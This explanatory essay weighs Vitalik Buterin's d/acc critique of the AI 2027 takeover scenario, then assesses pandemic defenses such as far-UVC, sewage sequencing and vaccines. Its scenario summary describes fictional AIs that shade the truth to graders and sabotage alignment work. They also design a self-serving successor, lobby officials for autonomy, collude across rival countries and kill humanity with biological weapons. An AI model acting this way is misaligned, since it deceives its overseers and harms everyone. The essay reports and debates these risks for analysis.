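# The d/acc critique of AI takeover scenarios: does AI 2027 underrate human defenses?

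## What are AI 2027 and d/acc?

AI 2027 is a detailed story, with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 onward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, an AI system kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a small group of people stays in charge.

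d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, is a program that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has promoted since 2023. It calls for speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. In July 2025 Buterin wrote a critique of the race ending from this standpoint. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk, and answered it passage by passage.

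The AI that kills people in AI 2027 is both misaligned and superintelligent. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because developers train a huge neural network by rewarding answers and actions they like, rather than writing its goals into it directly. Good behavior is equally consistent with a model that has adopted the intended goals and one that has learned to please whoever is grading it. A misaligned AI need not be hostile. In the story, one model shades the truth to impress the company's staff but otherwise does its job. Its successor schemes against the company because it understands that their goals conflict.

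A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, including persuading a senator and designing a vaccine. A chess program doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at chess.

### The race ending

The plot centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever developer is ahead. Other American companies trail it by three to nine months. DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, is about six months behind in 2026 and narrows the gap in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal the model Agent-2.

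OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. AI 2027, the source of the milestones below, expresses this speed-up as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better training methods. With a multiplier of 4, OpenBrain learns in one week what its human staff alone would learn in four.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending | Multiplier |
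|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

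The first and last rows are nine months apart. The multiplier leaves out computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier. AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is about five times faster in June 2027, when the multiplier reaches 10.

**March 2027.** The superhuman coder is Agent-3. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because experiments still need chips and time, and extra coding labor brings diminishing returns.

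**In September 2027**, Agent-4 arrives, and even a single copy running at human speed does AI research better than any person. It is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and graders could tell honest claims from honest-looking ones only in a narrow, checkable domain. As a result, Agent-4 has a drive to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It plans to give its successor goals that suit Agent-4.

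OpenBrain finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against it. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that the undisturbed model was sabotaging them. Probes that read its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during tasks that give it no reason to have them. Meanwhile, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

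In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo about the findings to the *New York Times*, and the uproar pushes the White House to set up a joint committee of officials and company managers. The safety team asks the committee to shelve Agent-4. But DeepCent is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. The story forks here. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain instead goes back to a weaker model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read.

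**November and December 2027.** Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then tries to gain autonomy by ordinary means: it produces evidence that reassures the committee, gives excellent advice and trades favors among politicians. AI 2027 says that even a superintelligence might not be able to talk a typical person into just anything, so it doesn't depict that. In its view, the plot would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. By the end of the year, Agent-5 is talking directly to powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders.

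Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at this point. It holds off because people could still shut it down and, as Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the notes, because people still have the lead in physical capabilities and access to nuclear weapons. It values reliability over speed. Still, AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

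In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public based on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy). The safety case correctly shows that Agent-5 refuses malicious requests from users, but it doesn't address Agent-5's own goals. The economy booms. DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned in a somewhat different way, recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each then warns its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

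Both governments respond by opening special economic zones, where AI plans everything and officials waive the usual rules. Human workers build the first factories there, taking instructions from Agent-5 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some weapons and consumer goods, but mostly more factories. By the end of the year they make a million new robots a month, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. AI 2027 compares this with the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligent managers could manage such a conversion about five times faster.

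In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose peace. America and China will each replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want both nations to flourish. It is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, and once it is installed it has no rival. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people live on a generous basic income. Consensus-1 delays its takeover because its odds of success improve every month.

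By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. It expands around human settlements for about three months. In mid-2030, about two and a half years after the first superintelligence, Consensus-1 decides that people are too much of an obstacle. It releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed before they kill, and sends drones after the survivors.

### How firmly the authors hold it

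Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues explain in a footnote on the first page of AI 2027 that the story shows "something like our mode" and that their median dates are somewhat later. Readers often took the title for a stronger claim, that the scenario's events would begin in 2027. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail. For example, a forecaster might give a 5 percent chance to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, and 13, 10 and 8 percent to the next three years (invented numbers). Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2030, when her running total first passes 50 percent. Lifland's actual median for the superhuman coder was also 2030 when the scenario came out.

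Kokotajlo told LessWrong readers that he felt bad for not having said this more often. When a commenter pointed out that he had named the scenario "AI 2027", he replied that a colleague had urged him to call it "AI 2028" and that he should have listened. The group has since revised its forecasts, starting with a July 2025 update that made its median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later.

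AI 2027 hedges about more than dates. It treats its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 on AI is speeding up AI research and extrapolating past trends is no longer reliable. In the story, AI goes from competent research engineer to better than all humans at everything in about a year, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. It compares forecasting the period after Agent-4 to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than oneself. It describes a definite path anyway, because "the AI finds a way" would have taught nobody anything. The team says it is "not particularly attached" to that path, and it explored other branches and invited critics to write their own.

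AI 2027 also identifies specific steps that could go differently. If the AIs that first automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment becomes much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about human well-being to some extent. On the pessimistic side, they find it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming.

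So showing that 2027 is too early, or that a particular step is unlikely, does not contradict much of what AI 2027 asserts. But AI 2027 does make a general claim, listed among the takeaways in its summary, that once superintelligent AIs exist and are widely used, their goals will determine the future. This is the claim that d/acc challenges.

### d/acc

Buterin set out the idea in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin discussed the essay's three attitudes to technology: hostility, enthusiasm for accelerating it, and his own, which shares the enthusiasm but is selective about what to accelerate. Buterin (2025), in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of his follow-up essay, says a technology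 should both improve people's ability to defend themselves more than their ability to do harm and spread power out, so that no small elite decides what is right for everyone. The "d" therefore stands for decentralized, democratic and differential as well as defensive. His model is Switzerland, with its democracy and mountains, rather than a feudal lord who protects the peasants from inside his castle. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

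Superintelligent AI is the main exception to his optimism. Buterin writes that if built in the wrong way, it could cause catastrophe or leave humanity permanently without power, with no chance to learn from the mistake and fix it. This sets him apart from people who want to accelerate everything. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that the essay does not reduce to a single instruction such as "slow down" or "go faster". By the July 2025 essay that Kokotajlo reposted, Buterin was saying plainly that slowing superintelligent AI is good, and that ten years of preparation would be safer than three. He suggested an international treaty on the most advanced computing hardware as the least intrusive way to slow it. He and Kokotajlo therefore agree on much, including the danger of staking everything on one dominant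 AI that its makers believe to be aligned.

### Who took part

Buterin's essay disputes the last step of the AI 2027 scenario, not its dates. He thinks this step comes too easily because the attacker's powers grow rapidly while human defenses stay roughly the same. Only two people who worked on the scenario took part in the 53-comment thread of replies. Kokotajlo wrote by far the most, and Lifland added a short comment on whether humans in 2028 could learn to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one.

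The other commenters gave their own views, and they don't all agree with AI 2027. Tom Davidson was the most hopeful of the regular participants about what defenders could do, and argued with Kokotajlo at length. Lukas Finnveden conceded points to both men but thought that several misaligned AIs would probably join forces. Abram Demski, after what he called a somewhat thorough skim, thought Buterin's argument failed on the scenario's own terms. Thane Ruthenis discussed a side question, whether people could hold a superintelligence to a bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, said he had not yet read the essay but objected to the general line of thought.

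Buterin does not appear in the thread. Kokotajlo invited him to write a short alternative scenario, running to about 2035, in which people start preparing defenses early and the misaligned AIs fail to take over even though they have won the trust of political and corporate leaders. Kokotajlo predicted that anyone who tried to write one would run into trouble over who builds the defenses and when, but said he hoped he was wrong.

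## Does the scenario assume that human defenses stand still?

Most critics of AI 2027 attacked its dates. Besides leaving those alone, Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, sets aside the question of whether superintelligent AI is dangerous by default. He does say that he expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and that his case gets stronger the later it comes. Kokotajlo agreed that extra years would leave more room for defensive technology. But Buterin wants the argument to work even on the scenario's own calendar. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

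1. In the race ending, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power between 2027 and 2030.
2. By 2029, the same world has cured cancer and aging and can upload minds. By 2030, nanobots are an emerging technology.
3. A world that can do those things could also protect people from engineered diseases, hacking and manipulation far better than the world of 2025 can.
4. People outside the leading AI's control would have that protection, because they would have powerful AI too.
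5. Against people with that protection, an attack would probably not kill nearly everyone at a stroke.
6. So a misaligned superintelligence does not make extinction a foregone conclusion. How easily it could kill everyone depends partly on what people build beforehand.

Buterin reaches premise 4 by considering what happens when "instead of just one side getting AI superpowers, both sides do". He doesn't number his steps, and he never defends this premise as a separate claim.

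He argues that AI 2027 is inconsistent because it accepts the first two premises but leaves everyone's defenses roughly where they were. He takes the medical milestones from the scenario's infographic. The scenario's text is more cautious, with "cures for most diseases" by late 2029 and no mention of aging. That difference only slightly weakens his argument, since a world with cures for most diseases would also be far more advanced than the world of 2025.

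Buterin often agrees with the objection that real governments could not refit their buildings and hospitals in four years. But in AI 2027, the strongest AI covers fields and icecaps with factories and solar panels by 2030. He reasons that the second-strongest AI could surely install some sensors, lamps and air filters in the same period. He argues similarly about software. If millions of copies of a superintelligent AI could not write code without exploitable flaws, he would conclude that superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes.

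Both examples rely on the rule that anyone who grants a capability to the attacker should also grant it to the defender. This is a fair test of what is technically possible, but it doesn't establish who has the technology, which is the subject of premise 4.

### Three preconditions

Buterin goes some way toward answering that. He says his countermeasures could save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

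- **Local control.** Local authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, including defenses against diseases and drones, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- **Resistance to hacking.** Consensus-1 can't break into every other country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
- **A willing public.** Consensus-1 doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

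Suppose a city could install air filters, sensors that spot unknown viruses, and drones that intercept other drones. If the agencies running this equipment answer to Consensus-1, they ignore the sensors' alarms. If the agencies are independent but Consensus-1 can get into their systems, it disables the sensors and grounds the drones. And if the residents believe there is no threat, or that anyone preparing for one is a criminal, the city never buys the equipment.

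Because the case needs all three conditions, it can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 percent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. But they probably aren't independent, because a government that trusts a misaligned AI may let it run the police, write the software and reassure the voters. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance would stay at 70 percent, and the case would depend almost entirely on whether governments come to trust that AI.

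Buterin is least sure about local control of physical security, which he thinks "could go both ways". Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones. If AI forces them all to rebuild their physical security quickly, he expects choices made in the next few years to determine the outcome. Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, the American data-analysis contractor, or they could combine local development with open-source technology. He spends much more of the essay on hacking and persuasion, because he thinks pessimists tend to see those as lost causes.

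Kokotajlo agreed that the three conditions would be enough to keep a single strike from wiping everyone out, but not that they would be enough to win the war that might follow. Even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, he wrote, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first condition was supposed to deal with this, since it implies that Consensus-1 might not control a single unified military even within the United States. He doubted that AI police forces could stand up to a national AI military, but he thought the government might well buy its military AI from several companies, which would divide control within the armed forces. Kokotajlo replied that America could arm itself in a way that was safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He didn't expect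 it to, because that would slow the country down against China, officials had already decided that the AIs were aligned, and the AIs themselves would be lobbying very skillfully. On local control, he and Buterin disagree much more about what governments will choose to do than about what they could do.

### What everyone else has in the story

The table lists what people outside OpenBrain get in AI 2027 leading up to the race ending, and how they use it. Readers can check from the table whether the scenario really keeps everyone else's defenses fixed.

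| Who | What they have | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing US companies | By July 2027, AIs approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January | Push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain |
| The public | From July 2027, Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee | Make apps and video games, automate office work, treat it as a friend |
| US allies | From August 2027, limited access to some copies of Agent-3 for the Five Eyes intelligence alliance | Discover in October that they have been seeing obsolete models; European leaders demand a pause |
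| China | In late 2027, AI two to three months behind OpenBrain's, much of it in isolated data centers | Withstands American cyberattacks and seeks a treaty; in 2028, its AI sides with Agent-5 |
| Patients | In 2028, new medicines every week, which move through the US drug regulator faster than ever but still very slowly | Get treatment; by late 2029, most diseases have cures |
| US and Chinese militaries | By 2029, bird-sized drones that hunt insect-sized ones, and new missile interceptors | Arm against each other on the advice of their AIs |

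The scenario does not literally assume that human defenses stand still. Capabilities outside OpenBrain grow a great deal, and some of them are defensive. For example, after the theft of Agent-2, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then, 40 percent of China's AI computing power is at a site whose external connections have been closed, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

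OpenBrain also becomes harder to steal from. According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, it closes enough of its high-bandwidth connections that a second theft like the first would take more than three months. Later, some copies of Agent-4 constantly try to break into the company's network while others patch the holes they find. This is close to Buterin's hope that a developer's AI will find bugs before an attacker does, except that Agent-4 is also the attacker OpenBrain has to defend against.

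The charge holds up much better for biology. In July 2027, an outside evaluator retrains Agent-3-mini on public data and finds it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. The government believes terrorists who got hold of the model might well destroy civilization. As protection, the model stays on OpenBrain's servers, where it reliably refuses such requests. Nobody in the race ending improves ventilation, builds a network to detect new viruses or prepares vaccines, even though almost three years pass between this warning and the attack.

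AI 2027 partly explains the complacency. Earlier fears about AI-enabled bioweapons don't come true, so by December 2027 people dismiss the remaining worriers as Luddites. That makes complacency believable for most of the public, but less believable for every government, since India, Israel and Russia were worried enough two months earlier to join Europe's call for a pause.

The other actors also have a lot of hardware. In August 2027, American companies hold 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China holds 10 percent. That leaves 50 percent with other American companies and 20 percent with the rest of the world, so most of the total belongs to neither of the two leading projects. The White House has a contingency plan to seize the trailing companies' data centers for OpenBrain, but the race ending never shows it doing so. Readers don't learn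 what those companies run on their machines in 2028 and 2029, or whether anyone asks them for help with defense.

### Who owns the technology

Kokotajlo answered the charge: "I don't see the contradiction." In his view, the amazing technologies of 2028 and 2029 exist, but nearly all the developers are OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs or systems derived from them, and these are working together toward misaligned goals. Once the two sides make a deal, he thinks, the rest of the world can no longer affect the outcome.

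He added that, as far as he could recall, the scenario didn't settle this. His "headcanon" (a fan's term for something they believe about a story that the story doesn't state) was that the leading companies spend 2028 absorbing their competitors, partnering with them or crushing them. The slowdown ending includes a merger of the American projects, and he imagined a merger in the race ending too.

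This reply is logically sound. An AI that can cure cancer must be extraordinarily good at biology, but a city may still be unable to get it to build a virus detector. A misaligned AI would have good reason to hand out cures, which earn trust, and to withhold a device that would expose its own attack. Buterin suggests that people could escape into robot bodies by uploading their minds, but in the race ending, robots scan people's brains only after killing them.

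But the reply also depends mostly on ownership, which AI 2027 only partly establishes. By the end of 2027, people in government, the media and the military are choosing among software products and smaller AIs that Agent-5 designed. By 2030, the AIs have completely captured government and media. Both details fit Kokotajlo's account, but the scenario doesn't show how dozens of other companies and countries lose the ability to build anything independently between those dates. Buterin is right that this is a gap, though it isn't a contradiction.

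It is also unclear how much of the scenario Buterin accepts. Abram Demski read him as granting everything up to the point where the AI kills people. If that's right, his argument has a serious problem, because he would also be granting that governments have handed their militaries to the AIs and that most people wouldn't resist. Local control and a public willing to resist would be mostly gone before Consensus-1 released anything. Alternatively, Buterin may grant the technology but imagine different politics. Then he is describing another scenario, and AI 2027 can be consistent even if his ends better.

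The second reading fits the essay better. Buterin describes the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else as a knob that people can turn. He also accepts that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up. Kokotajlo's 2028 is such a world. So they largely agree about what would happen if two misaligned AIs owned all the best technology, but they disagree about how likely that is and whether people could prevent it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since written *AI 2040*, a scenario with much wider access, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and share the AIs they do permit with the whole world.

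Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and says that nobody should act as though they were near-certainties. He asks for the same caution about the specific details of AI 2027. His claim that extinction isn't inevitable requires only a reasonable chance that some capable defenders stay independent and that what they build works.

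## Could better air, testing and vaccines stop an engineered pandemic?

The AI in the race ending kills most people with disease, so Buterin begins his case for defense with pandemics. His argument uses R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to three more, then nine, then twenty-seven. R is the average number each case infects once some people are immune or protected. If R stays below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

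Buterin's rough estimate is that better ventilation, filters and germicidal lamps might cut transmission fourfold. If people learned at once that they were infected and quarantined, that might cut it another threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the airways might cut it by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). He puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x" or more, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

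Measles is a hard test because it is one of the most contagious diseases known, with a textbook R0 of 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut brings that down to between 0.7 and 1.0, which is just enough. A tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles keeps spreading, though much more slowly. The claim about measles therefore holds only near the top of Buterin's range. Most respiratory diseases are far easier to stop. The original strain of Covid had an R0 of about 3, which even a tenfold cut would have reduced to 0.3. But an engineered disease could be at least as contagious as measles.

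### How many people need the protection?

Those figures assume that the defenses work everywhere. Suppose instead that they reach only a share c of all transmission, and that they cut the transmission they reach by a factor of k. Then:

R = R0 × (1 − c + c/k)

The term 1 − c is the share of transmission that the defenses never reach, and c/k is the share that gets past them. If a disease has an R0 of 15 and the defenses cover 90 percent of transmission and cut that part 18-fold, R is 15 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 2.25, so new infections still more than double with each round. Two-thirds of the remaining transmission comes from the 10 percent that the defenses don't cover.

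Setting R to 1 and solving for c gives the coverage at which an epidemic stops growing: c = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − 1/k). The table lists this coverage for several diseases.

| R0 | All three defenses (k = 18) | Low end of Buterin's range (k = 10) | No testing (k = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| 3 | 71% | 74% | 80% |
| 6 | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| 15 | 99% | Full coverage isn't enough | Full coverage isn't enough |

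The last column matters most for AI 2027, because the weapon in the race ending spreads silently. People who feel well have no reason to take a test, and a test for known viruses may miss a new one. Without testing, air filters and immune boosters would together cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 1.5 = 6, so a disease with an R0 of 15 would still have an R of 2.5 even if both reached everyone.

Coverage here means a share of transmission, which is harder to achieve than the same share of buildings. A city could put lamps in every school, office and station and still not prevent infections at home. Leaving the job to enthusiasts would achieve almost nothing. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's repost, guessed that fewer than 1 percent of people would have prepared, and 1 percent coverage would only reduce an R0 of 3 to 2.97.

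Multiplying the three factors together also assumes that each defense works just as well when the others are in place. In practice they overlap, which could matter. Someone who quarantines at home no longer infects colleagues, so the lamps at the office prevent no further infections from that person. The infections still to prevent are in the household, where there may be no lamps.

The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. People who refuse tests or vaccines often live near one another, and a disease can keep circulating among them even when the national average R is below 1. The defenses also reduce transmission much less if the same people miss all of them. If each defense covers 80 percent of transmission, the total cut is about fourfold when the gaps fully overlap, compared with about sevenfold when they are independent.

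### Cleaner air

Cutting the concentration of airborne virus in a single room by a factor of four is a fairly modest goal. If the air is well mixed, the concentration is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces it, so going from two air changes an hour to eight would be enough.

Far-UVC lamps could do much more. Their ultraviolet light, at wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometers, inactivates microbes but appears safe for skin and eyes within the legal exposure limits, so the lamps can run in occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which far-UVC had the same effect on airborne bacteria as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Cleaning the room's air helps less when two people are talking face to face, because each breathes in what the other breathes out before it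 mixes with the rest of the air.

Results from real buildings are much less impressive. The best evidence comes from care homes, where residents are frail and spend most of their time indoors.

Kristensen and her colleagues ran their own trial in 12 Danish homes with 635 residents over the winter of 2024–25. Ten homes carried on as usual. One home got far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, and its residents had 88 percent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment, after adjusting for age. Another got lamps in its common rooms and bedrooms, and its residents had only 31 percent fewer, with a confidence interval from a 77 percent drop to a doubling.

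If the lamps were responsible, the home with more of them should have done at least as well. The researchers did not assign homes at random, so other differences could explain the result. For example, the home that did best also had its common rooms cleaned every day, unlike most of the others. The infection count included urinary infections, which mostly don't spread through the air, and one co-author works for the company that makes the lamps. The team calls its results preliminary. Expressed as factors, they range from 1.4 to 8, which includes Buterin's 4 but is too wide to favor it over other values.

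The Australian trial by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), is more rigorous. It used conventional ultraviolet appliances, which disinfect air as it passes through them. The researchers divided each of four care homes into two zones, switched on the appliances in one zone chosen at random, and then swapped the zones repeatedly over two years. There were 9 percent fewer infections with the appliances on, a difference that could be due to chance. An analysis the team added later found 12 percent fewer infections a week. Both results give a reduction factor of about 1.1.

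Air filters did no better in a British trial that randomly assigned 48 care homes to receive portable purifiers and 47 to go without. According to *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, the researchers found no evidence that the purifiers reduced winter respiratory infections. But they counted a home as compliant if its purifiers ran at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly used the lowest setting because of the noise. Joseph Allen of Harvard said the data showed only that a small HEPA filter doesn't work when it's turned off. He and another air-quality scientist calculated that the purifiers provided one or two air changes an hour, while American health authorities recommend five.

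The coverage formula suggests why the Australian result could be so small even if the lamps worked well. They were only in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. If a tenth of transmission happened in those spaces, eliminating all of it there would lower R by only 10 percent.

Infection counts are also an imperfect guide to R. A modest cut in R can prevent many infections over several rounds of transmission, but staff and visitors also keep bringing in infections from buildings without lamps. The trials therefore don't refute a fourfold cut in R from treating all shared air, though they show that nobody has reliably achieved anything like it and that people unplug, turn down and misplace the equipment.

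Better evidence should come from trials in care homes. Kristensen and her colleagues knew of one randomized trial of far-UVC in such homes, designed for Nova Scotia by Nix, Meeker and colleagues and described in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. In France, researchers installed 848 conventional ultraviolet devices in 12 homes. Some contain a hidden filter that blocks the light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work, according to the protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*. That trial's second winter ended in April 2026. Companies already sell far-UVC lamps, but the technology is still being tested in a few buildings and is far from covering most of a country's indoor air.

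### Telling people they are infected

Buterin's threefold cut in transmission depends on devices that detect an infection within hours, without any action by the person. Speed matters because people who learn late have already infected others. If 80 percent of infected people isolate perfectly once alerted, cutting transmission to a third requires alerting them before they have caused one-sixth of the infections they would otherwise cause.

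Ordinary testing is much slower than that. Jerome Leis, who helped lead a trial of faster testing in Toronto, said in CTV News' *Rapid on site testing at LTC homes could prevent 8000 ER visits* that care homes often wait days for results. His trial covered 20 homes with 3,963 beds. According to CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers*, some homes received a machine for PCR, a test that copies a known genetic sequence until there is enough to detect. The findings suggest that on-site testing could keep some residents out of the hospital, but they aren't evidence of a threefold cut in transmission. PCR also can't detect a pathogen unless part of its genetic sequence is already known.

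### Finding a new disease in sewage

Infected people shed genetic material, and much of it ends up in the sewers. With metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory can read fragments of all the genetic material in a sewage sample instead of testing for one virus at a time. In principle, this can warn a population about a virus nobody has seen before, even when the people carrying it don't feel ill.

Detecting a virus in sewage is difficult because hardly any of the genetic material there comes from the virus. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads the sewage-monitoring team at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, estimated in a talk at a defense conference that when 1 percent of a city has caught Covid in the past week, about one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. For flu, the share is ten to a hundred times smaller.

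Those numbers allow a rough estimate of what detection costs. Suppose that infections double every week, that a virus sheds like Covid, and that analysts need to see 100 of its fragments before they raise the alarm. If they read a billion fragments a week, they reach 100 when about 1 percent of the city has been infected. At Kaufman's price of about $900 per billion, sequencing at one site costs roughly $47,000 a year. Catching the virus at 0.1 percent takes ten times as much sequencing, and at 0.01 percent a hundred times as much.

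Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues made a more careful estimate in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (2025) by combining sewage data from four earlier studies with figures on how many people were infected at the time. The table shows the predicted yearly cost of running one site, depending on how much of the population has been infected by the time the virus is detected. The wide ranges mostly reflect differences between the studies, such as how each laboratory prepared its samples.

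| Type of virus | Alarm at 1% infected | Alarm at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, which people shed heavily in feces | $52,000–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Like Covid | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like Covid, with a kit that concentrates known respiratory viruses | $69,000–$101,000 | $69,000–$287,000 |

The kit makes detection much cheaper and early warning affordable, but only for the familiar respiratory viruses it was designed to catch. Grimm and colleagues warn that it may make unexpected viruses harder to see. Early warning could therefore be very expensive for unfamiliar diseases, which are the ones that matter in AI 2027.

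Kaufman is more optimistic about a system that also uses nasal swabs. He thinks about $10 million a year could pay for one that detects a new pathogen before one person in a thousand has caught it, although he stresses the uncertainty. That is a trivial sum for a large government, so if he is even roughly right, money isn't the main obstacle.

Some American sewage is already being monitored for pathogens. CASPER, a coalition of American laboratories that includes SecureBio, collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). SecureBio (2026) reports that the network has detected measles 21 times and once picked up a single case in an area of more than a million people. That is very sensitive, but SecureBio points out that nobody has checked how many cases the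 network missed. Lungfish (2026), a related sequencing project, says it found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case there. Britain is further behind. Its public health agency, the UKHSA, announced a program for detecting pathogens in sewage in August 2025, when the work was still in development.

The American network is also slow for this purpose. At best, it takes seven days from taking a sample to warning a local health department. SecureBio sees a way to cut that to five days and, with much more money, to three. If infections double every three days, they grow fivefold in a week, so a virus that had infected one person in 1,000 when the sample was taken would have infected one in 200 by the time the health department was warned.

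Recognizing a completely new pathogen is harder still. Kaufman's team can already flag known viruses and many signs of genetic engineering. It is also developing methods that look for any sequence growing exponentially, but these need more data than the team has. Kaufman says that flagging a sequence just because it is unfamiliar is a major research problem. So Buterin's premise that sequencing can catch an unknown virus is plausible, but it describes where the technology is heading more than what it does in 2026.

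### Vaccines and drugs

The smallest of Buterin's factors, 1.5 from a general immune boost, sounds like the easiest to achieve, though he offers the number as an illustration, not a measurement. A flu drug has come close. *Efficacy of Baloxavir Treatment in Preventing Transmission of Influenza* (Monto et al., 2025) found that treating flu patients with the antiviral baloxavir cut transmission to the people they lived with by roughly 30 percent, a factor of about 1.4. But baloxavir works against flu, and patients have to start it soon after symptoms appear, so it wouldn't help against a new virus that causes no symptoms.

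Vaccines can do far more than that once they exist. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public eleven months later. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to get from a new threat to a usable vaccine in 100 days.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late against a fast epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects others after about five days, and the outbreak is detected when one person in a thousand has had the disease. If each person infects three others on average, infections double about every three days, and the epidemic reaches most of the population little more than a month after detection. If cleaner air and quarantine have cut that average to 1.2, infections take 19 days to double. About 4 percent of people have then had the disease 100 days after detection, when the vaccine is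 ready for the rest.

Buterin's proposed defenses can slow a disease's spread enough for a vaccine to arrive, even if R stays above 1. This is a better argument for them than the claim about measles, but it assumes that someone can manufacture and distribute billions of doses, which also takes time.

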